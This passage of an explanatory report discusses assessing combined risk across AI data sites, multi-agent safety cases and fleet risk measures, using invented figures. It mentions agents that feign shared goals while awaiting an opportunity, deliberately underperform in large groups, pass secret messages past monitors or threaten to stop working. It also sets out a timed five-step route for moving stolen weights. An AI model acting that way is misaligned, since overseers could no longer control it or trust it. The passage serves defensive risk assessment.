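A useful check on this is to give a skilled team all ten models at once. The team can ignore any it doesn't need, so in principle it can do whatever a smaller group of the models would allow. If it succeeds, the developer can repeat the test without each model in turn, leaving out any that prove unnecessary. After at most ten more tests, only the models needed for that method remain. Other groups among the ten may also be dangerous, so the developer should keep looking. If the team fails with all ten, the reliability of that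 result depends on the team's skill, since it may have overlooked the right combination or organised the models badly.

### When many AI systems act together

A developer may run thousands of agents, far too many to test in every combination. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss how to make a safety case for such a collection, which is a structured argument that it is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They divide the collection into small subsystems, such as an agent and the program that monitors it. They first assess what each subsystem could do alone, and then what several could do together.

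They reject the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which earlier gave the chance of at least one theft, for subsystems acting alone, because if one tries to cause a catastrophe and fails, the developer may notice and stop the others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of being caught. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the developer shuts everything down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance falls to about 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

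This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and happen one after another. But an AI system that fails without being caught may learn from it and do better next time. If all 100 attempts happen at once, the developer has no time to respond, so the chance returns to 63%.

To assess subsystems acting together, Clymer and colleagues suggest three steps.

The first step is to list harmful strategies that are easier for several systems than for one. For example, the systems might act at the same time to overwhelm the developer's controls. Systems that run hospitals or electricity grids might threaten to stop working, and a large group might solve a problem that is too hard for any single member, such as designing a biological weapon.

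The second is to estimate whether the systems could carry out these strategies. For a strategy that relies on pooling knowledge, the developer could measure how quickly the quality of research improves across groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Qi and colleagues have already run groups of up to 128 agents on harmless tasks, so part of this is practical. A pilot study may help the developer decide how large a group to test. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a larger team would contribute independent evidence. The agents might deliberately perform badly in large groups, but Clymer and colleagues think checking a random sample of their outputs would reveal extreme cases.

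Many joint strategies also require secret communication, so the developer could estimate how many forbidden messages would get through undetected. That estimate is useful only if it covers every channel, including ones like the package service that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face.

The third step is to predict whether the systems would act together. They might all be pretending to share the developer's goals while waiting for an opportunity. A malicious instruction might also spread from one system to another, as might a harmful idea that arose among them. Using models with different vulnerabilities can help prevent this spread. Copies of M at A and C would offer no such protection, since a message that misled one would probably mislead the other.

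Whether the models would choose to cooperate matters less when a human attacker directs them, because the attacker supplies the intention. The developer then only needs to know whether the models would comply, which the joint tests can measure fairly directly. Predicting what AI systems would choose to do by themselves is much harder. A cautious developer without good evidence about this would assume that they might cooperate, and rely on limiting what they could achieve together.

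## A complete assessment, worked through

With a list of the holdings, the links between them and some idea of what they could do together, an assessor can reach a verdict in six steps:

1. Group the holdings that one failure would open.
2. List the ways in which somebody could misuse, steal or destroy them, separately or together.
3. Judge the harm in each scenario.
4. Estimate how likely each scenario is, including common causes.
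5. Add up the scenarios that do not overlap.
6. Compare the totals with tolerances that the developer set beforehand.

This procedure has no track record. The closest published method seems to be the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows. That method is meant for the misuse of AI models, mainly in cyberattacks, not for stores of weights and chips. Published assessments of several AI sites together are hard to find, if any exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus even on the state of the art for modelling the risks of a single system.

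### Grouping the sites and listing the scenarios

The fictional developer's model M takes up two terabytes. B has 25-gigabit links to both A and C, because A sends its nightly backup to B and C's engineers archive their experiments there. The only direct link between A and C is a 10-megabit one for administration. These details and all the probabilities, harms and tolerances below are invented.

The earlier search found that the cluster administrator's account opens A and C, and gives access to B through the backup password stored at A. All three sites therefore count as one asset for anyone who controls that account. The technician's account opens only C. The developer's management, or a government with power over it, could order staff to use all three sites together. The calculation leaves out foreign intelligence services, which would need a separate calculation with higher probabilities.

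Harm is in units of $10 million. Theft of M does 100 units of harm, as before, and training M again costs 10. Misuse of C's 2,000 chips can do 10 units of harm with C's open-weight model and 50 with M. If harm is proportional to the number of running copies, misuse of M can do 100 on A's 4,000 chips and 150 on all 6,000. A real assessor would get these figures from joint tests.

A dishonest administrator might prefer C to A, although A has more chips. A's chips serve customers, who would complain if their answers slowed down. C's chips run experiments and may stand idle all weekend.

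Moving M from B to C is a different offence from stealing it. The Department of Energy's 1988 order for nuclear sites distinguishes theft, the unauthorised removal of material, from diversion, which includes putting material in a protected area where it does not belong. M would stay on the developer's own network throughout the move, so an alarm that monitors only traffic leaving that network would not detect it.

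### Adding up the misuse scenarios

Each year, there is a 1% chance that somebody misuses the administrator's account. In four out of five of these cases, M is running at C before anyone notices. In the rest, an alarm stops the transfer, but the intruder has already used C's open-weight model.

| Scenario | How it starts | Chance per year | Harm in units | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
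| C alone | Technician's account | 2% | 10 | 0.200 |
| C alone, after a failed transfer | Administrator's account | 0.2% | 10 | 0.020 |
| M from B on C's chips | Administrator's account | 0.8% | 50 | 0.400 |
| A alone | A's own operators | 0.2% | 100 | 0.200 |
| All three sites | Management or a government | 0.05% | 150 | 0.075 |
| Total | | 3.25% | | 0.895 |

No incident belongs in two rows, so the assessor can add the rows. Two separate incidents could happen in the same year, but that is rare enough to ignore here. The 50 units in the third row already include the 10 that C could do alone, so an assessor who also entered those 10 under "C alone" would count them twice.

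Suppose the developer tolerates 0.7 units of expected harm from misuse a year, or $7 million. The total of 0.895 is too high.

Reviewing the three sites separately would have led to the opposite conclusion. A's reviewer finds 0.2 units and B's finds none. C's reviewer knows that two accounts give access to the site, and multiplies their combined chance of 3% by 10 units to get 0.3. The total is 0.5 units, well within the tolerance. It leaves out 0.32 units from M's extra harm at C (0.8% of 40 units) and 0.075 from the people in charge, whom a site reviewer would probably not think to assess, for a difference of 0.395.

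### Theft and loss

The chance of theft at each of A and B is 2% a year, as in the earlier calculations. This time the administrator's account is a separate item, and the beta factor covers only shared causes that the link tests missed:

- Somebody steals M through the administrator's account in 0.5% of years.
- An unknown shared cause opens both sites in 0.3%, a fifth of the remaining 1.5%.
- Each site has a further 1.2% of its own.

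The developer avoids theft only if none of these happens, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.988² = 3.17%

Expected harm is a poor test for theft, because nobody can undo it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) handle irreversible events by capping their probability, and the same idea suits stolen weights. If the developer's cap is 2.5% a year, the developer fails this test too. That cap allows about one theft every 40 years, which is very lax by the standards of aviation. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

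For loss, suppose the same three probabilities apply to destruction. The backup password adds another route. If an intruder also uses it to delete B's copy in a quarter of the cases that start at A alone, the chance of losing both copies is

1 − 0.995 × 0.997 × [1 − 0.012 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.012)] = 1.11%

At 10 units for retraining, the expected harm is 0.11 units a year. The developer tolerates 0.2, so loss passes.

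### Repairing the weak link

The developer could keep the backup password only at B, as suggested earlier, so that the administrator's account no longer gives access to B. An intruder could still send M from A to C over the 10-megabit link, but that would take 18 and a half days. If staff always caught the transfer in time, the administrator's account would add only 1% of 10 units to misuse.

Alternatively, the developer could disconnect B from every network and have staff carry encrypted drives there. Suppose this also cuts B's own chance of theft from 1.2% to 0.2%.

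| | Tolerance | As found | New backup password | B disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, expected units | 0.70 | 0.895 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Chance of theft | 2.5% | 3.17% | 3.17% | 2.18% |
| Loss, expected units | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Changing the password fixes the misuse problem but does not reduce the risk of theft, because the administrator's account still gives access to A. Disconnecting B fixes both problems, but it takes staff time, and the archive would lag further behind A unless someone carried a drive every night. A developer who had looked only at the path from B to C would probably have changed the password and still had too high a risk of theft.

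### Does the verdict survive?

The misuse total depends heavily on two inputs that nobody knows well: q, the chance that somebody misuses the administrator's account, and s, the share of transfers that finish before anyone stops them. With the other figures fixed, the total is

0.475 + q × (10 + 40s)

| Chance of misuse, q | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
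| 1% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.74 |

Four of the nine results are within the tolerance of 0.7, so a threefold error in q would change the verdict. If q is 0.3%, the developer passes without any repair. At 3%, it fails even after a repair, with a total of 0.775. The repair is enough if q is below 2.25%.

Still, the repair lowers the risk in every cell of the table, so the assessor can be more confident in recommending it than in judging whether the developer passes.

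The conclusion about theft is less sensitive to the shared fraction. A larger shared fraction lowers the chance of at least one theft, but that chance stays above 2.5% until roughly two-thirds of the unexplained risk is shared.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then draws values at random from those ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The resulting spread would show the developer how often the total exceeds 0.7. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine attack scenarios, using nine security experts' estimates of how much AI helps the attackers. Nine people may be enough to show where experts disagree, but they could all share a mistaken assumption.

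Another approach, described in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), is to start from data on something comparable, such as older automated machinery, and add a small chance of an extreme failure. For the administrator's account, an assessor might start from records of misused accounts at cloud companies. Attackers may want M more than they want an ordinary company's files, so the rate taken from those records could be too low.

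*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods, which combine an expert's estimate with later evidence. Suppose we give the 1% estimate the same weight as one incident in 100 years of records. After ten years without an incident, the estimate falls only to 1/110, or 0.91%. One incident in those ten years would raise it to 2/110, or 1.8%. A few years without an incident at one developer therefore provide very little evidence about q, and pooled records from many developers would be far more useful.

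### The same case under four rules

The four rules below are ways to decide whether B and C together need the stricter protection that A has. The first two compare misuse harm with a threshold of 40 units. The sum of fractions uses the earlier figures, counting each copy of M as half a threshold and setting the threshold for chips at 5,000 H100-equivalents.

The roll-up analysis, borrowed from nuclear security, counts an intruder's actions and the time each one takes:

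1. Sign in at A with the administrator's account: 5 minutes.
2. Find the backup password in A's files: 30 minutes.
3. Sign in at B with that password: 5 minutes.
4. Copy M to C over the 25-gigabit link: 11 minutes.
5. Load M onto C's chips and start it: 40 minutes.

The total is five actions and 91 minutes. Unless an alarm goes off, nobody checks C's jobs between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, so an intruder has 63 hours. The analysis treats B and C as one holding, which can cause 50 units of harm.

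| Rule | Result for B and C | Threshold | Stricter protection? | Result with B cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single site | 10 units | 40 units | No | 10 units |
| Plain sum | 0 + 10 = 10 units | 40 units | No | 10 units |
| Sum of fractions | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 1 | No | 0.9 |
| Roll-up analysis | 91 minutes, then 50 units | 63 hours and 40 units | Yes | No credible route, 10 units |

The first three rules all miss the risk of combining what B and C hold. The highest-site rule detects only a site that is dangerous alone, and neither B nor C is. The plain sum scores B at zero because B has no chips, so it leaves out the 40 extra units of harm that M would add at C.

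The sum of fractions comes close to 1.0, but only by luck. Another 500 H100-equivalents at C would bring it to 1.0 and trigger the stricter regime. None of the first three results changes when the developer cuts B off, so the developer gains nothing under those rules by doing so.

Applying the rules to the whole developer does not help much either. The highest site score is 100 units, the plain sum is 110 and the fractions add up to 2.2. All three results exceed their thresholds, but site A alone would exceed them. An assessor would confirm that the developer has a dangerous site, which was already known, but would learn nothing about the path from B to C.

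Roll-up also has weaknesses. It finds only the routes that somebody thinks of, and the 50 units had to come from a separate judgement of joint capability. The time limit is easy to get wrong, since a new rota at C could change the 63 hours without anyone telling the assessor.

The Department of Energy's 1988 order also required controls to stop any single authorised person from stealing or diverting a Category I quantity of nuclear material. A developer could adopt the same rule for M, but would not meet it, because one administrator can carry out all five listed actions.

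### A risk measure for fleets of agents

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, borrow from the methods that bank supervisors use. (The paper is preliminary and gives their own views.) They consider a fleet of AI agents that may run on the same model. For each agent and each type of harm, they calculate

mismatch = exposure that could become active − containment that could respond in time

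Exposure and containment both depend on conditions. In an invented example, an agent could do 100 units of harm, and controls could contain 50. On a calm day, 10% of the exposure is active and 90% of the containment works, so the mismatch is 10 − 45 = −35. In a crisis, 80% of the exposure is active and only 30% of the containment works, so the mismatch is 80 − 15 = 65. Averaging the two days gives 15, which understates the danger in a crisis.

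The method adds up all the agents' mismatches separately for each type of harm, so excess protection against fraud cannot compensate for weak protection of privacy. It then takes the expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years.

This is easy to calculate for the fictional developer's misuse scenarios. The worst 1% of years consists of 0.05% with 150 units of harm, 0.2% with 100 and 0.75% with 50:

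(0.05 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.75 × 50) / 1 = 65 units

After either repair, the last group falls from 50 units to 10 and the expected shortfall falls to 35. The ordinary average of 0.895 does not show this, because almost 97% of years have no misuse.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents to a fleet does not reduce the risk per agent from a flaw they all share. Suppose each agent causes an average of 1 unit of harm a year from its own independent faults, and a flaw in the common model has a 1% chance of adding 100 units for every agent at once. As the fleet grows, the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases approaches 100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 21 units. Without the shared flaw, it approaches 1 unit. For the fictional developer, this means that extra copies of M do not protect against a flaw in M.

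Agents that react to one another can make this worse. If each passes on half of the average harm among its peers, the total doubles. Even agents running different models could fail together if they all deferred to one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that deference rises under stress a conjecture, since no experiment has tested it.

The paper's measure was made for agents, not storage sites. An assessor could adapt it by treating misuse of the administrator's account as a crisis in which C's exposure rises from 10 units to 50. But the assessor would already have to know about the path from B to C, because applying the formula does not reveal it. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative, and estimating real ones remains an open problem.

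### CENTRY: data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually monitors one AI system in use. It compares what the AI does with what it expected, infers which component may be responsible for a surprise, and restricts that component if necessary. Its basic equation is additive:

total risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

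Each of the three parts has a limit, called a risk budget. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that interactions between the parts may contribute to the total risk, and they assign the effects of those interactions to the parts using whatever rating procedure the assessor adopts.

How the risk is split can decide the verdict. Suppose M on C's chips has a risk of 50, none of it from data, and hardware and the model each have a budget of 30. Splitting the risk equally assigns 25 to each, and both pass. Assigning 10 to hardware and 40 to the model exceeds the model's budget, although nothing about the sites has changed. The paper allows for separate interaction terms where appropriate and calls the three-part version a deliberately restricted first approximation. For B and C, a separate term would be much clearer, because the developer could see that cutting the link between them removes that term.

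CENTRY also needs behaviour to observe. M's files at B do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips, so CENTRY could not give a warning while they sat in the archive. It could help to detect misuse once M was running at C. Banerjee and Raju prove many guarantees, but these hold only under conditions that a developer would have to demonstrate for each deployment, and their worked example uses illustrative values.

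### When the whole exceeds the sum

A risk measure R is subadditive if the risk of two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y)

Banks like this property because it lets them use the sum of their departments' risks as a safe upper limit. Expected shortfall has it however the losses depend on each other, but value at risk, a common alternative, does not. Value at risk is the loss that a firm will not exceed with some stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose two sites each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100 units. Each has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. Together they have only a 92% chance of losing nothing, so their combined value at risk is 100.

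B and C seem to break the rule whichever measure the assessor uses, since 0 + 10 is less than 50. This is because the inequality compares losses that already exist, but joining B and C creates a new one.

Giving that new loss its own entry makes the sum an upper limit again. For the worst 1% of years, the expected shortfall is 20 units for A's operators, 10 for C and zero for B. These add up to 30, well below the true figure of 65. Adding 32 for the extra harm from M at C, and 7.5 for the scenario in which management or a government uses all three sites, raises the sum to 69.5, slightly above the true figure.

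The combined risk of two holdings exceeds the sum of their separate risks when each supplies something the other lacks. Examples are weights and chips, an encrypted file and its key, or a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies. Two clusters of chips can also exceed the sum if together they can finish a training run that neither could finish alone in a useful time.

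Perrier's method can represent such cases because it allows the total to be any function of the parts, but someone still has to choose the function. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists capturing these interdependencies as an unsolved problem.

### How assessments go wrong

Most errors leave signs that a second reviewer can look for.

| Error | Example at the developer | Sign |
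|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Thefts from A and B count as 200 units | The total harm rises when someone adds an identical copy |
| False independence | The chance of losing both copies is 2% × 2% | The joint figure is exactly the product of the separate ones |
| Splitting | Three subsidiaries each hold 4,900 H100-equivalents | Holdings bunch just below the threshold of 5,000 |
| Stale inventory | A new account opens B and C | Logs show logins or copies that the list omits |
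| False precision | A report gives the misuse risk as 0.895 | Small changes to the inputs reverse the verdict |

Wrongly assuming that events are independent can make an attack look too difficult, as well as making backups look too safe. If each of the five actions in the roll-up analysis has an 80% chance of success, multiplying gives a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five succeed. But an attacker skilled enough for the first action may well manage the rest, so the true figure could be close to 80%. Jackson and colleagues note that some models based on FAIR, a widely used method for cyber risk, treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how each probability depends on others, can represent these dependencies, but they need many more estimates and become hard to calculate as they grow.

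Splitting is difficult to prove from one owner's holdings, since a company may have good reasons for a cluster of 4,900. An excess of clusters slightly below 5,000 across an industry is stronger evidence, because owners who ignored the threshold would be expected to have about as many slightly above it. Assessors can guard against splitting by grouping holdings by links and ownership before applying any threshold.

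An assessor can avoid false precision by reporting ranges. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, gives risk levels in bands. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than single figures do, but a band can be too wide to show whether a risk is within tolerance. If one band ran from 0.1 to 1 unit, it would contain the developer's misuse risk both before the repair (0.895) and after it (0.575), although only the second figure is below the tolerance of 0.7. The assessor should then report that the evidence does not show whether the developer passes, but that the repair lowered the risk.

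### When the sites have different owners

So far, one developer has owned everything. Suppose instead that a storage company owns B and a cloud company owns C. Each company can see its own accounts, but neither can see whether a password from its systems is being used in the other's.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the company as a whole is the most important level for auditors to analyze. It warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved of a developer's many systems. A company-wide audit would have found the path from B to C if the sites had a single owner, but with three owners, separate audits of all three companies could miss it.

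The developer is the obvious first choice to assess the sites together, because it owns M and can write inspection rights into its contracts. But it has a reason to prefer a favourable answer, and a cloud company may refuse to show it systems that other customers also use. An independent auditor appointed by all three companies could see each list in confidence and tell each company only about links that affect its own site. That would work as long as every company took part. If one declined, the assessment could miss the connection between the sites.

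A public authority could require participation, much as Europe's chemical rules make some neighbouring operators share information. Nagaraj and Lee give an economic reason to do so, which is that connected firms spend too little on prevention when much of the benefit goes to others. In the worked case, cutting the link reduces misuse harm by 0.32 units a year, or $3.2 million, so a repair costing $1 million a year would be worth doing. But if the cloud company bore only a tenth of the harm, it would save $320,000 a year and might reasonably refuse to pay.

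An authority cannot easily inspect the government that runs it, and it would need an agreement between states to assess sites in several countries. It would also need staff who could keep the assessment current. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, disclosure in tiers so that different readers see different amounts, and institutions that can maintain risk models over time.

The finished assessment is itself dangerous. Each company's list of accounts may be fairly harmless alone, but a thief who obtained the combined assessment would have the five actions in order, with the time needed for each. The assessment needs at least as much protection as M, and the assessor should add it to the list of holdings.
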